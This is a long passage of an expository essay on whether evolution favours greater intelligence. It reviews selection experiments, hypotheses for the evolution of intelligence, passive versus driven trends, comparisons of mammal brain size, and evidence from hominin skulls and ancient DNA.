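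Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies from the lines that learned well lived about 15 per cent shorter lives than unselected flies. They also tested flies that other breeders had selected for long life, and found that these were almost 40 per cent worse at learning when young. As with the guppies, the skill was narrow. Avoiding a smell for a few hours is very different from reasoning, and the drawbacks of a better memory in a fly may not resemble those of better planning in an ape.

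According to the breeder's equation, a trait might stay the same either because it isn't heritable or because S is near zero. Both species changed quickly, which shows that guppies' brain size and flies' learning were heritable (the estimate for guppy brain size is about 0.63), so selection already had variation to act on. The most likely reason that cleverer guppies and flies hadn't already evolved in nature is that cleverer individuals didn't leave more descendants. This inference isn't certain, because the guppies' ancestors had lived in laboratory tanks since 1998, and a population in a tank can accumulate variation that predators or hunger would remove in a river.

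### Conditions that change the balance

If intelligence has an optimum, it is much higher for crows than for clams. To explain the difference, biologists have proposed several conditions that make greater intelligence more beneficial.

A changing environment can favour greater intelligence, but only if it changes at a moderate rate. Dornhaus explains that when the best behaviour stays the same for many generations, selection hardwires it, as in the cactus bee. When the best behaviour changes too fast, or the available cues are unreliable, an animal does as well by choosing at random as by learning. Learning evolves between these extremes. Sticklebacks that live near the bottoms of lakes, among fixed landmarks, are very good at learning them, while open-water sticklebacks, which have no reliable landmarks, never evolved the skill.

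This idea has good support as an account of learning. The evidence that it also applies to large brains comes from comparisons between species. Bird species with large brains survive better in the wild. When people release animals in new places, large-brained species of mammals, birds and reptiles are more likely to establish themselves, but Kotrschal and colleagues note that this doesn't hold for fishes. Such comparisons can't rule out that some other feature of large-brained species, such as long parental care, explains these results.

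Food that is hard to find or extract may also favour intelligence. Some animals have to crack, dig or fish out what they eat, and others must remember where and when fruit will ripen. Among primates, fruit-eaters tend to have larger brains than leaf-eaters of similar size. Spider monkeys, for example, have far larger brains than the closely related howler monkeys, which eat more leaves. But fruit also contains more usable energy than leaves. Fruit-eaters may have larger brains because finding fruit takes more thought, or because fruit supplies the energy a larger brain needs, and the correlation alone doesn't show which.

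Other animals can be harder to deal with than food. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar showed in 1992 that primates living in larger groups have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain that he regarded as its thinking part. Group members compete for food and mates, deceive each other, form alliances and keep track of favours. This could produce an arms race, because the benefit of being clever depends on how clever one's rivals are. In the model, the benefit curve shifts whenever rivals become cleverer, and the optimum shifts with it. The race still ends when the drawbacks of further intelligence outweigh its benefits, just as trees competing for light eventually stop growing taller.

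The evidence for the social hypothesis is weaker outside the monkeys and apes. Rae reports that group size doesn't predict brain size in birds, or reliably in lemurs and their relatives, and that the evidence for whales and dolphins is tentative. Many birds that pair for life have large brains without complicated politics. Rae therefore prefers a combination of difficult foraging and social learning, which primates, crows, parrots and dolphins all show. That is a reasonable guess, but testing it also requires looking at animals that aren't especially clever. Dornhaus counts social learning among the skills that biologists have found in insects, so social learning alone can't be enough to favour greater intelligence.

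Mate choice is the last of the usual candidates. A peacock's tail does nothing for his survival, and it evolved because peahens prefer it. Dornhaus suggests that mate choice may be the most plausible explanation for the human brain, since ordinary advantages in survival and reproduction seem to her too small to explain it. If so, intelligence like ours would be an accident and about as rare as a peacock's tail.

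There is little direct evidence for this, but there is a hint in the guppies. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* reports that selection for larger brains also changed the traits with which males attract females. A preference for colourful males could therefore enlarge brains as a side effect. But that isn't a preference for intelligence, and female choice wouldn't by itself explain why women's brains are as capable as men's, since it can produce traits that only males have, such as the peacock's tail. Supporters have to add that both sexes were choosy, or that the genes for intelligence work in both.

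### Is human-level intelligence usually a handicap?

These conditions apply to many species, so it is puzzling that only one has become intelligent enough to build telescopes. In *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, the biologist Stefan Arold (2020) argues that intelligence like ours is normally a disadvantage, and that selection removes it before it develops very far.

Arold argues that human-like intelligence doesn't seem harder to evolve than powered flight. Flight requires extensive changes to the body, yet it evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. The human brain is roughly a scaled-up primate brain, and it grew through the kinds of changes that are common in evolution. Tool use, social learning and elaborate communication have each appeared in several groups of animals. Arold therefore concludes that something must usually make the drawbacks of human-like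 intelligence outweigh its benefits.

Arold proposes that high intelligence does damage through the emotional and social complexity that comes with it. Capuchin monkeys are clever enough to get food that most animals can't reach, but they also harass other animals for no apparent gain, and fights with other capuchins are their main cause of death. In humans, some of the genes that build complex brains also raise the risk of mental illness. Intelligence can also deplete the resources it helps an animal get. On some islands in Thailand, macaques use stone tools to open shellfish so efficiently that they are running out of large shellfish, and may eventually have no use for the tools. Arold speculates that early humans avoided these harms because their brains grew very quickly and they lived at very low densities, around ten people per 100 square kilometres.

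In a reviewer's report published with the article, the psychologist Robert Sternberg agreed that human intelligence has many harmful aspects but wasn't convinced that natural selection had anything to do with them. He objected to Arold's definition of human intelligence as the kind that "enables development of advanced technology-based societies like ours", since humans had no such technology for most of their history. Arold answered that the brain evolved for other uses and made advanced technology possible later, much as feathers existed long before flight. Sternberg also pointed out that serious mental illness affects a fairly small share of people, and that those who do most to wreck the environment are largely past the age of having children.

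The neuroscientists Rafael Bretas Vieira and Atsushi Iriki were more sympathetic, and approved a revised version. But they noted that intelligence can also reinforce itself, because clever animals reshape their surroundings in ways that make cleverness more useful. They also raised the possibility of sexual selection. Arold replied that both processes occur in many species and so can't explain why humans are unique. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks such processes reliably produce intelligence, but a weaker one to Dornhaus, who thinks the human case was a rare accident. Arold conceded that he had not identified the harmful feedback.

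Under the breeder's equation, selection removes intelligence only if the more intelligent members of a population leave fewer offspring than the less intelligent ones. His examples don't show this. Capuchins often kill each other, but that doesn't mean the clever ones die more often. Macaques skilled with stones eat better than the others until the macaques use up the shellfish, and then every macaque on the island goes short, including those that never learned to use a stone. Harm that falls on everyone equally can ruin a species without making the selection differential (S) negative.

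Arold's evidence also fits the possibility that intelligence like ours needs many things together, such as free hands, a rich diet, a long childhood, a social life in which skills can accumulate, and a flexible system of communication. Even if each is fairly common, the full combination could be very rare. Arold thinks this explanation is unlikely because other animals have had several of them, but he admits that nobody can yet say which are essential or calculate how often they would occur together in one animal.

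## Does the history of life show a trend toward greater intelligence?

The history of life appears to show a trend toward greater intelligence, since the first living things had no nervous system and the Earth now has crows, dolphins and people. In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that complexity can rise in this way without anything pushing life toward it, and his argument works equally well for intelligence.

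His explanation was the passive trend described earlier. Anything much simpler than a bacterium would die, so lineages near this limit can become more complex but hardly any simpler, and average complexity rises even without a bias toward it. Similarly, a random walker who starts beside a wall tends to get further from it over time. He is as likely to step toward the wall as away from it, but he can't pass through it.

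### A thousand lineages and a floor

Suppose that 1,000 lineages start with an intelligence of 0, the lowest possible. At every step each lineage goes up or down by 1 with equal chance, except that a lineage at 0 has to go up. After n steps their average intelligence is about √(2n/π), or about 8 after 100 steps. By then the highest of the thousand will usually be a little over 30, but about 80 lineages will be back at 0, and roughly half will be at 6 or below.

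Someone who traced only the ancestors of the highest lineage would see a climb from 0 to more than 30, and might well conclude that something had driven it. The climb would be even larger with more lineages. With a million, the highest would be close to 50 after the same 100 steps.

Now suppose that each lineage goes up 70 per cent of the time.

| After 100 steps | Up 50% of the time | Up 70% of the time |
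|---|---|---|
| Average | 8 | 41 |
| Highest | a little over 30 | about 70 |
| Lowest | 0 | about 10 |

The unbiased version is called a passive trend, and the biased version a driven trend. The biologist Daniel McShea drew this distinction in 1994 and proposed ways of telling the two apart. The simplest is to track the minimum, which rises along with the average in a driven trend but stays near the lower limit in a passive one.

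Biologists can also compare ancestors with their descendants and count how often a trait went up or down. A lineage that starts at 0, the minimum, can only go up in either kind of trend, so biologists can detect a bias only by using ancestors well above the minimum, whose descendants could have moved either way.

McShea's other test uses skew, or how lopsided a distribution is. In the unbiased version, the thousand lineages are skewed, with many low values and a long tail of high ones. If the floor caused this skew, a subgroup far out in the tail, which has never been near the floor, should spread about evenly in both directions. If a bias in the lineages caused it, the subgroup should be skewed too. This test can miss a driven trend, because a steady upward bias can raise a whole subgroup without skewing it. Real trends may also be mixtures, and *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale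 Evolutionary Trends* (Wang, 2001) introduces a method for dividing a trend into driven and passive portions.

Horses show how misleading an average can be. Gregory (2008) explains in *Evolutionary Trends* that horses hardly changed in size for their first 35 million years, when they weighed between about 10 and 50 kilograms. After that, some lineages grew, some stayed the same size and some shrank. Museums used to show horses growing steadily over the full 55 million years. If the dwarf horse *Nannippus* had been the only survivor, few people would have noticed a trend toward large horses.

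Gregory also warns that "passive" doesn't mean random. A trend can be passive even when selection acts strongly on every lineage, as long as selection favours different traits in different lineages.

The minimum level of intelligence across all life hasn't risen, since bacteria are still everywhere and have no nervous system. That rules out a strong push toward greater intelligence in every lineage. But a trend can be passive across life as a whole and driven within a smaller group, so animals that already have brains might still tend to evolve larger ones.

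### How to compare a dolphin's brain with a whale's

Fossils don't preserve behaviour, so biologists who study ancient intelligence mostly measure the space inside skulls. Larger animals tend to have larger brains, and the usual way to allow for this is the encephalization quotient, or EQ, which the palaeoneurologist Harry Jerison introduced:

EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^0.67)

Both masses are in grams. The denominator is the expected brain mass for a mammal of that size, so an average mammal has an EQ of 1, and a human has an EQ of about 7. *Origin and Evolution of Large Brains in Toothed Whales* (Marino, McShea and Uhen, 2004) lists a bottlenose dolphin of about 207 kilograms. The formula predicts a brain of 437 grams, but the dolphin's is 1,759 grams, so its EQ is 4.0. For a sperm whale of 36 tonnes, the formula predicts a brain of nearly 14 kilograms, but the whale's is about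 8 kilograms, so its EQ is 0.58.

The sperm whale illustrates the problem with using EQ to measure intelligence. Its brain is about 60 per cent heavier than an elephant's, according to Marino, Connor and colleagues in *Cetaceans have complex brains for complex cognition*, but its EQ is well below the mammalian average. We can't determine from the skull whether brain weight or EQ is the better guide to its intelligence. EQ also depends on the exponent in its formula. Some biologists prefer 0.75 over 0.67, which lowers the sperm whale's score from 0.58 to 0.32.

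More recent work suggests that no single exponent is right. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, compared 1,504 mammals and found that the relationship between brain and body size is curved. Among the largest mammals, brain size changes about 44 per cent less with body mass than among the smallest. A formula that ignores the curve predicts too large a brain for very large animals, and so understates their relative brain size.

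Even with a perfect correction for body size, a relatively large brain would be hard to interpret. A species can end up with one by evolving a smaller body. Smaers, Rothman and colleagues (2021) point out in *The evolution of mammalian brain size* that biologists have often assumed, without testing it, that relative brain size reflects selection on the brain. Shultz and Dunbar (2010) mention a comparison with computers in *Encephalization is not a universal macroevolutionary phenomenon in mammals*: a computer's size indicates its power only among machines that use comparable technology.

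EQ still has some use. Mussini (2023), in *Children of time*, calls measures of relative brain size imperfect but informative, noting that they correlate with tool use, innovation and problem-solving in quite different groups of animals. They are probably most reliable for comparing close relatives of similar size.

### Brains that grew and brains that shrank

Toothed whales, which include dolphins and sperm whales, are a good test because some have the highest EQs of any animals except humans. Marino and colleagues used CT scans to measure the braincases of 66 fossil skulls and added 144 modern specimens. Their sample covered 62 species and 47 million years.

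Relative brain size jumped twice in the evolution of toothed whales. The first jump came about 35 million years ago, when they arose from older whales, and was mostly due to smaller bodies. The average body shrank from 1,654 to 207 kilograms, while the average brain grew only from 749 to 782 grams (with only five specimens in each group). The second jump came by 15 million years ago, with the origin of the branch that includes dolphins and porpoises. That branch's average relative brain size hasn't changed significantly since.

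The team then looked for a driven trend. They estimated the relative brain sizes of ancestors on several evolutionary trees and counted increases and decreases between neighbouring points. Increases were slightly more common, but chance could explain the difference. A weak bias toward increases would be hard to detect in a sample like this, but a strong one should have shown up.

Marino's team thought the first jump might be related to echolocation, which requires a lot of sound processing. But *Brain size evolution in whales and dolphins*, which later added measurements from extinct baleen whales, reports that large brains evolved before echolocation did. After that, relative brain size increased independently in several groups, including oceanic dolphins, and fell in others, including right whales and river dolphins.

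Evidence from carnivores comes closer to showing a driven trend. In *The Evolution of Encephalization in Caniform Carnivorans*, Finarelli and Flynn (2007) studied the branch that contains dogs, bears and weasels, and increased the number of fossil forms with estimated brain volumes from 11 to 60. Relative brain size rose in parallel in every major group of the branch, except perhaps skunks. But when the researchers compared ancestors with descendants, they couldn't rule out random drift.

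The rise may not have been gradual either. In the dog family, Finarelli (2008), in *Testing hypotheses of the evolution of encephalization in the Canidae (Carnivora, Mammalia)*, found two levels of relative brain size, a lower one in the extinct subfamilies and early relatives of modern dogs, and a higher one in the group that includes all living dogs. The best explanation was a single increase. Live Science's *New Questions About Purpose of Big Brains* reports that Finarelli and Flynn (2009), in *Brain-size evolution and sociality in Carnivora*, found at least six separate changes in brain size using data on 289 species of carnivore. A handful of changes, each in one branch, looks more like the result of selection under particular circumstances than of constant pressure toward larger brains.

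Shultz and Dunbar compared the relative brain sizes of 511 living and fossil mammals with the dates when each kind of animal first appeared. Relative brain size rose over the whole sample. It rose fastest in primates, about five times as fast as in carnivores, and also rose in whales and in the group that includes horses and rhinos. Insectivores showed no significant trend, and neither did the even-toed hoofed mammals as a whole, although camels and their relatives did. Among carnivores, the dog-like branch showed a trend but the cat-like branch didn't.

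The orders with stronger trends also had more species that live in stable groups, which Shultz and Dunbar count as support for the social hypothesis. The correlation is high, at 0.92, but it is based on six orders. Live Science's report on the carnivores gives several cases that fit the hypothesis poorly, such as bears, which live alone but whose brains grew relative to their bodies.

Venditti and colleagues took the curve into account and used a stricter test. They estimated how much relative brain size had changed along every branch of the mammal family tree, then checked whether the species whose ancestors had changed most also had the largest brains. If increases and decreases had been equally common, there would be no connection. They found one in only three orders: rodents, carnivores and, most strongly, primates. The brain had grown on more than 80 per cent of primate branches, but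 the body on fewer than 65 per cent.

The two studies disagree about whales and horses, probably because one tested for an upward slope over time, while the other used a stricter test that requires repeated change in the same direction. A single lasting jump can produce an upward slope by making later species larger-brained on average than earlier ones, even if increases and decreases have otherwise been equally common. The toothed whales would fit this pattern.

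Primates pass both tests, and the evidence that their trend was driven is strong. Their relative brain size has been rising for over 55 million years, since long before humans existed. But a trend that appears in primates and not in most other mammals needs a cause particular to primates. Venditti's team suggests several, including diet, social life, and grasping hands guided by stereoscopic vision. Anyone who claims that evolution generally tends toward intelligence would have to explain why bats' brains shrank. Neuroscience News' *Largest Animals Have Smaller Brains Than Expected* reports that this happened very rapidly when bats first arose and that their brains have changed slowly ever since, perhaps because of the demands of flight. Relative brain size also fell in some extinct relatives of the elephant.

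### The elephant's nose

Frank Drake, the astronomer who made the first radio search for alien civilisations in 1960, believed that brains had improved steadily in all varieties of animals. So did many of the students and experts at astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver's lectures. In *Paleontological Tests*, Lineweaver (2007) calls this belief the "Planet of the Apes Hypothesis", after the 1968 film in which apes evolve to fill the place humans left empty.

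The main evidence for a trend toward greater intelligence was a graph by Jerison that shows the encephalization quotient (EQ) rising over 200 million years. Lineweaver objects that people chose to plot EQ because humans have the highest. Elephants have the longest noses of any living animal, so he invents a "nasalization quotient", the ratio of nose length to body length, and draws a similar graph that rises for 200 million years and ends with the elephant. Any extreme trait will produce such a graph, since an animal that has it must have had ancestors with less of it. Humans also have unusually small olfactory lobes, the parts of the brain that handle smell, so the same method could be used to claim a universal trend toward smaller ones.

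This is a very good reason to ignore the human line when looking for a general trend. Following that line is like tracing the winner's ancestors in the thousand-lineage example. But that reason doesn't justify ignoring the lines for dolphins, birds, and the hoofed mammals and carnivores, which also rose on Jerison's graph. Lineweaver replies that most lines stayed flat, and that a single line can represent one species or thousands. He is right that a fair count would give each group equal weight. The later studies of mammals come closer to such a count, and they found more increases outside the human line than his flat lines suggest, though not a universal rise.

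Lineweaver also argues that if human-like intelligence, which he defines as the ability to build a radio telescope, were so useful, animals on separate continents should have evolved it independently. Australia has been isolated for tens of millions of years, and its marsupials evolved counterparts of moles and wolves but not of people. He also cites octopuses, which have been evolving separately from humans for about 600 million years, and dolphins, which have had large brains for about 20 million. Neither has built a telescope, though he grants that living underwater may be part of the reason, as may the dolphins' lack of hands.

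These failures are strong evidence against the idea that human-like intelligence is inevitable within tens of millions of years, but only weak evidence against the idea that it is fairly likely over a longer time. If five independent trials each had a 90 per cent chance of producing a human-like species, all five would fail only once in 100,000 times. If each had a 20 per cent chance, all five would fail about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

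The trials may also interfere with each other. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) raises the possibility that one human-like species prevented another, closely related one from surviving alongside it. That can't explain why no human-like species evolved before humans did. Several kinds of dolphin with large brains for their body size have also lived in the same seas for at least 15 million years, so more than one large-brained species can exist at a time.

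### Crows, elephants and octopuses

In the 1990s the astronomer Carl Sagan and the biologist Ernst Mayr argued about whether intelligence was likely to evolve on other planets. Sagan wrote that, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid". Mayr answered that bacteria, fungi and plants had never become smart, and that among more than 28 major groups of animals, intelligence had evolved only in the group that includes vertebrates and, doubtfully, in the octopus and its relatives. Sagan replied that bacteria had evolved smartness, because they were our ancestors, but this missed Mayr's point about the lineages that stayed bacteria.

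But Sagan had a better argument. There might be many routes to intelligence, which together could make it fairly probable even if each is unlikely. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris developed this line of thought in *Life's Solution* (2003). He collected cases of convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar features. Examples include flight and sabre teeth, which evolved in cats and in a South American relative of the marsupials. Conway Morris took this to mean that only a limited number of designs work, so the same ones keep evolving, and that something like human intelligence is among them.

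Mussini describes many cases of convergence in animal intelligence. New Caledonian crows make probes from hooked twigs and leaves to fish out food. They learn the designs partly from each other, and the designs vary by region, which hints that the crows improve on older ones. Goffin's cockatoos, which are parrots, make several tools and use them in sequence. Elephants break off branches to swat flies, and captive elephants can use unfamiliar tools. In South America, capuchin monkeys use stone tools, though their ancestors separated from the monkeys and apes of Africa and Asia more than 36 million years ago. If South America was one of Lineweaver's trials, evolution there produced at least stone tool use.

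Octopuses solve puzzles, find their way by memory and throw debris at each other. One species carries material to use later as shelter, which may show that it plans ahead.

Lineweaver doesn't think such cases are independent. He argues that two lineages can converge only as far as they have first diverged, and that most of their history is shared. Dolphins and humans shared an ancestor about 85 million years ago that already had a head, a small brain, and genes that had been shaping brains for some 500 million years. He compares these genes to a set of toggle switches. With the same switches flipping in thousands of species, we should expect a few to end up with large brains, just as tapirs, aardvarks and proboscis monkeys ended up with large noses.

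The octopus is harder to explain this way. Its last common ancestor with vertebrates probably had no brain, according to Mussini, so the two groups must have evolved complex brains separately. They still share genes and nerve cells, but these are much less specific than what dolphins and humans have in common.

Lineweaver is judging whether aliens would become intelligent, and shared ancestry matters a great deal for that question because aliens wouldn't have the switches. It matters much less for whether life on Earth tends toward intelligence. Such a tendency could exist if animals with brains inherit a set of switches that often produces larger brains. Cases outside our own lineage are also useful because our existence guarantees only that intelligence evolved in our ancestors, a problem discussed in a later section.

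Convergence doesn't show how often lineages failed to become more intelligent. A list of clever animals leaves out lineages such as clams. In the thousand-lineage example, dozens of lineages would be above 20 although nothing pushed any of them upward. The clever animals also lack human-like intelligence in Lineweaver's sense. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* argues that human intelligence differs from that of other animals less than people used to think, and that it is uncertain whether it was a "hard step", a transition so improbable that it wouldn't happen on most planets in the time available. Some other animals do use tools, as humans do, but this similarity doesn't show how often a toolmaking species goes on to build telescopes.

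### Has there been enough time?

Mussini has a different explanation for why no other species has built telescopes, which is that the prerequisites evolved only recently. He lists what a species needs before it can accumulate knowledge over generations, including high general intelligence, social life, tool use and culture. In the best-known clever vertebrates, these mostly appeared within about the last 34 million years. The earliest known relatives of elephants had an EQ of about 0.2, and sustained growth in their relative brain size began only around 30 million years ago. The oldest known crows lived about 15 million years ago.

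He makes the same argument about the octopus, Lineweaver's longest trial. *Nautilus*, a living relative that has kept its shell, has a simple ring-shaped brain. Octopuses probably became more intelligent after their ancestors lost their shells and had to avoid predators in other ways, and the most elaborate brains seem to have evolved several times within the group. The octopus lineage may have separated from ours almost 600 million years ago, but for most of that time it included no animal as intelligent as an octopus.

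Mussini attributes the clustering to the growing diversity of life. As species multiplied, their brains and behaviours became more varied, and it became more likely that some species would have everything it needed. He also argues that the last stage can't be very difficult, since hominins took at most 10 million years to get from roughly an ape's abilities to a modern human's, whereas the great transitions of early life were hundreds of millions or billions of years apart.

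The argument about timing weakens Lineweaver's case considerably, because a trial of 20 million years is much weaker evidence than one of 600 million. The argument about speed is less convincing, because a step can happen quickly in the lineage that takes it and still be unlikely. To know whether the last stage is easy, we would need to know how many species could have taken it and for how long. By Mussini's own account, apes, dolphins, parrots, crows and elephants had many of the preconditions for millions of years, and only one lineage of apes went further.

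He concludes that humans are probably the first species on Earth capable of building a technological civilisation, but probably not the last. Even if he is right, evolution needn't have been driving life toward intelligence. In the unbiased version of the thousand lineages, the highest value also keeps rising as lineages are added and time passes, while about half the lineages stay near the minimum.

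## Has selection been making humans more intelligent?

Among mammals, primates have the clearest trend toward larger brains, and it has gone furthest in humans. That leaves open whether selection has made humans more intelligent. Skulls show only how large brains were over several million years. DNA from old bones shows how common certain genetic variants were over the last 18,000 years, including variants that predict test scores today. Test scores themselves go back only about a century. Brain size, genetic predictors and test scores are different things, and in recent millennia they haven't moved in the same direction.

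### Seven million years of skulls

The earliest hominins, the species on our side of the split from chimpanzees, had brains of around 350 cubic centimetres, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. Three million years ago, *Australopithecus* had about 450, roughly the same as great apes today. *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals reached 1,350 to 1,500, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

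DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, estimated when brain growth sped up or slowed down. They fitted a chain of straight lines to the sizes of 985 braincases and dated the changes by where the lines met. Until 2.1 million years ago, brains grew by about 7 per cent per million years. Then they grew fast enough to more than double in a million years. From 1.5 million years ago, growth slowed to about 55 per cent per million years. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, instead finds growth from 2 to 1.5 million years ago and again from 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, with a long period of little change before each.

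At 55 per cent per million years, and with 25 years to a generation, a brain of 1,000 cubic centimetres grows by only about a hundredth of a cubic centimetre per generation. Yet Gingerich estimates that average brain size typically moved by 0.15 of a standard deviation from one generation to the next, about as much as biologists see in living populations. The standard deviation measures spread, and about two-thirds of individuals usually fall within one standard deviation of the average. For brain size in people today it is roughly 150 cubic centimetres, so a typical move would have been around 20, up or down. Gingerich had to infer this from fossils that are far apart in time, so the figure is rough. But if it is anywhere near right, almost all the changes cancelled out, as they did in the finches of Daphne Major, and the growth of the human brain is the small amount left over.

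Some hominins kept small brains, or went back to them. *Homo naledi*, which lived in southern Africa in the time of the Neanderthals, had a brain of 465 to 610 cubic centimetres. *Homo floresiensis*, which was about a metre tall and lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of only about 430 cubic centimetres and still made sophisticated tools. Its skull and teeth suggest that it descended from an early *Homo erectus* on Java with a brain about twice as large, according to *Unique Dental Morphology of Homo floresiensis and Its Evolutionary Implications*. If so, the brain halved in one line of toolmakers while it was growing in ours. DeSilva's team left both species out of its main calculation. When the team included them, the first two joints merged into a single burst of growth about two million years ago.

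Average brain size could have risen because brains grew within each species over generations, or because larger-brained species replaced smaller-brained ones while brain size within each species stayed much the same. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) compared these possibilities using 285 braincases, accounting for body size and how the species were related. Experts disagree about the hominin family tree, the ages of many fossils and sometimes which species a skull belongs to, so the team ran the analysis on 1,000 versions of the tree and the data.

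Later members of a species tended to have larger brains than earlier members, and this growth within species was enough to explain the whole rise in brain size. Growth was slow in early species such as *Australopithecus africanus* and faster in later ones, especially Neanderthals. In *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, Miller, Barton and Nunn had also found an acceleration, though they compared only species averages. Püschel's team takes the differences in growth rate between species as evidence against a single constant pressure toward larger brains. They think the acceleration fits a feedback in which larger brains made culture, technology or language possible, and these in turn favoured larger brains.

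This is good evidence that selection favoured larger brains within many hominin populations, but the data have large gaps. 184 of the 285 skulls had no estimate of body weight, so the team drew one at random from the range known for the species. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* argues against such selection because brain size often stayed the same for long periods, both in particular regions and across the Old World, whereas processes within species ought to have produced smoother growth. That objection counts against a steady pressure, but it is weaker against Püschel's team, who expect the pressure to have varied between species.

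### Larger brains as a by-product

Even if brains grew within species, selection may have been acting on another trait. If a farmer breeds only from the cows that give the most milk, her herd may also get heavier, because some of the same genes affect both milk and weight. The simple breeder's equation omits this effect because it deals with one trait at a time.

*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which brains grow this way. Each simulated female divides her energy between her brain, her ovarian follicles (the structures that release eggs) and the rest of her body. A larger brain lets her learn more skills, which she uses to get more energy. Her fertility depends on how many mature follicles she has, while her chance of surviving from one age to the next is fixed. Mutations change how much energy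 she gives to each tissue at each age.

Under some conditions, the mutations that enlarged the brain also left females with more follicles later in life, so these mutations spread. In the simulation of our species, adult brains grew from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms, close to the average for women today. For this to happen, individuals had to get much of their food from a difficult environment by their own skill, and those who already knew a lot had to keep benefiting from learning, as might happen where a culture has accumulated plenty to learn. González-Forero roughly reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species by changing only the mix of challenges, the benefit from learning and the way partners' skills combined.

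In the model, social life contributed much less to the evolution of large brains than many anthropologists would expect. Cooperation made brains smaller, because an individual could rely on her partner's brain instead of growing a larger one herself. Competition between individuals started arms races, but the energy that brains use kept them from settling at human size.

González-Forero concludes that the brain expanded in the model without direct selection for brain size. This is correct only in a technical sense, in which direct selection on a trait is the effect it has on fitness when every other trait stays the same. Follicles are the only bodily trait in the model's fitness formula, so direct selection on the brain was zero before the simulation began. But larger brains brought in energy, and energy produced follicles. When González-Forero included such indirect effects, selection at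 the start of the simulation favoured a larger brain at every age, which most people would call selection for brains.

The model is more useful for showing that the same selection pressure can produce a large brain or a small one. The simulated females are always under pressure to be more fertile, but the brain size that results depends on how they get their food and on their ancestral genes. Simulated hominins with different ancestral genes ended up with no brain at all under the conditions that otherwise gave rise to *Homo sapiens*. González-Forero says he has shown why the human brain could have reached its size, but has not established why it did.

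### Have human brains shrunk?

DeSilva's team found a third change in the trend in brain size, only 3,000 years ago. From then on, brains shrank about fifty times faster than they had ever grown. The team suggested that people in complex societies could store knowledge outside their heads and make decisions in groups, so each person could manage with a smaller brain. They compared this to ant colonies, which solve problems that no single ant could.

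Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, thought the shrinkage came from the sample. The skulls spanned nearly ten million years, but more than half dated from the last century. Only 23 came from the most important period, between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, and these were scattered from England to Mali and China, although complex societies arose at different times in different places. When they averaged the skulls from each century so that every century counted equally, the shrinkage disappeared. They concluded that human brain size had been "remarkably stable" for 300,000 years.

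DeSilva and colleagues (*Human brains have shrunk*, 2023) replied that this method gives one odd skull from a thinly sampled century as much weight as hundreds from another. They dropped a disputed nineteenth-century collection, added 16 skulls from the neglected periods, and compared the averages directly. *Homo sapiens* skulls more than 11,700 years old averaged 1,458 cubic centimetres, against about 1,300 for recent ones. The difference was between 100 and 150 cubic centimetres whichever modern sample they used. The anthropologist Maciej Henneberg had earlier found a similar drop in more than 14,000 skulls.

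The reply makes it likely that brains shrank, although 136 ancient skulls that happened to survive are not a random sample of the people who lived then. The date of the change is much less certain, because a before-and-after comparison can't show when it happened, and a few dozen skulls from around the world can't date it well either. Bodies became smaller too, but DeSilva's team reports an estimate that this would account for only about 22 cubic centimetres of the decrease.

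Smaller brains did not necessarily make people less intelligent. Albert Einstein's brain was about 1,291 cubic centimetres, slightly below today's average. Late Neanderthals' brains, at 1,459 cubic centimetres, were as large as those of *Homo sapiens* at the time.

More important for the question of direction, neither of the two teams found any growth in the brain of *Homo sapiens* between 300,000 years ago and the end of the last ice age. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Püschel's team that *Homo sapiens* was among the species whose brains grew faster. The disagreement may arise because the teams used different samples and only Püschel's adjusted for body size, but it leaves us without firm evidence that brains have grown at all since our species appeared.

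### Polygenic scores and ancient DNA

Geneticists can look for selection without relying on skulls. They start with living people, and compare hundreds of thousands of them at millions of places in the genome to estimate how much each copy of a variant raises or lowers some trait on average. A person's polygenic score is then a sum:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here β is the estimated effect of one copy of a variant, and x is the number of copies the person carries (0, 1 or 2). Suppose three variants have effects of 0.03, 0.02 and −0.01. Someone with two copies of the first, none of the second and one of the third scores 0.06 + 0 − 0.01 = 0.05. Real scores can include many thousands of variants.

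Researchers studying intelligence often use a score for years of schooling because the studies of schooling are larger. *Genetic Overlap between General Cognitive Function and Schizophrenia* reports a genetic correlation above 0.7 between schooling and general cognitive ability. At 0.7, the two would share about half of their genetic variation (0.7² = 0.49). The rest of the schooling score reflects other things, perhaps persistence or good health.

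Confounding can make a score misleading. If a variant is more common in a region with good schools, it will predict schooling even if it does nothing. Parents' genes also affect the home a child grows up in, so a variant can predict a child's schooling through its effect on the parent. Migration further complicates studies of ancient DNA, because when newcomers replaced much of a region's population, thousands of variants became more or less common at once without any selection.

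Akbari and colleagues show how serious this is in their study of ancient West Eurasians. In a simple analysis, the genetic predictor of height appeared to have changed over time, and chance would produce so strong a result less than one time in 10¹⁵⁰. When they allowed for ancestry, the change was no longer significant. Their method uses each person's genetic similarity to everyone else in the sample to predict which variants that person should carry, then tests whether knowing when the person lived improves the prediction.

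The rise in the predictor of intelligence-test scores survived this correction. The predictors of schooling and household income also rose, by 0.63 and 1.12 standard deviations per ten thousand years. Because the team still worried about confounding, they recalculated the schooling result with effects estimated in East Asian studies, where variation in ancestry is unrelated to migrations into Europe, and found the rise again. They also found it with effects estimated within families, which removes the influence of ancestry, though these studies are small and give much weaker evidence. Selection therefore probably did act on these variants.

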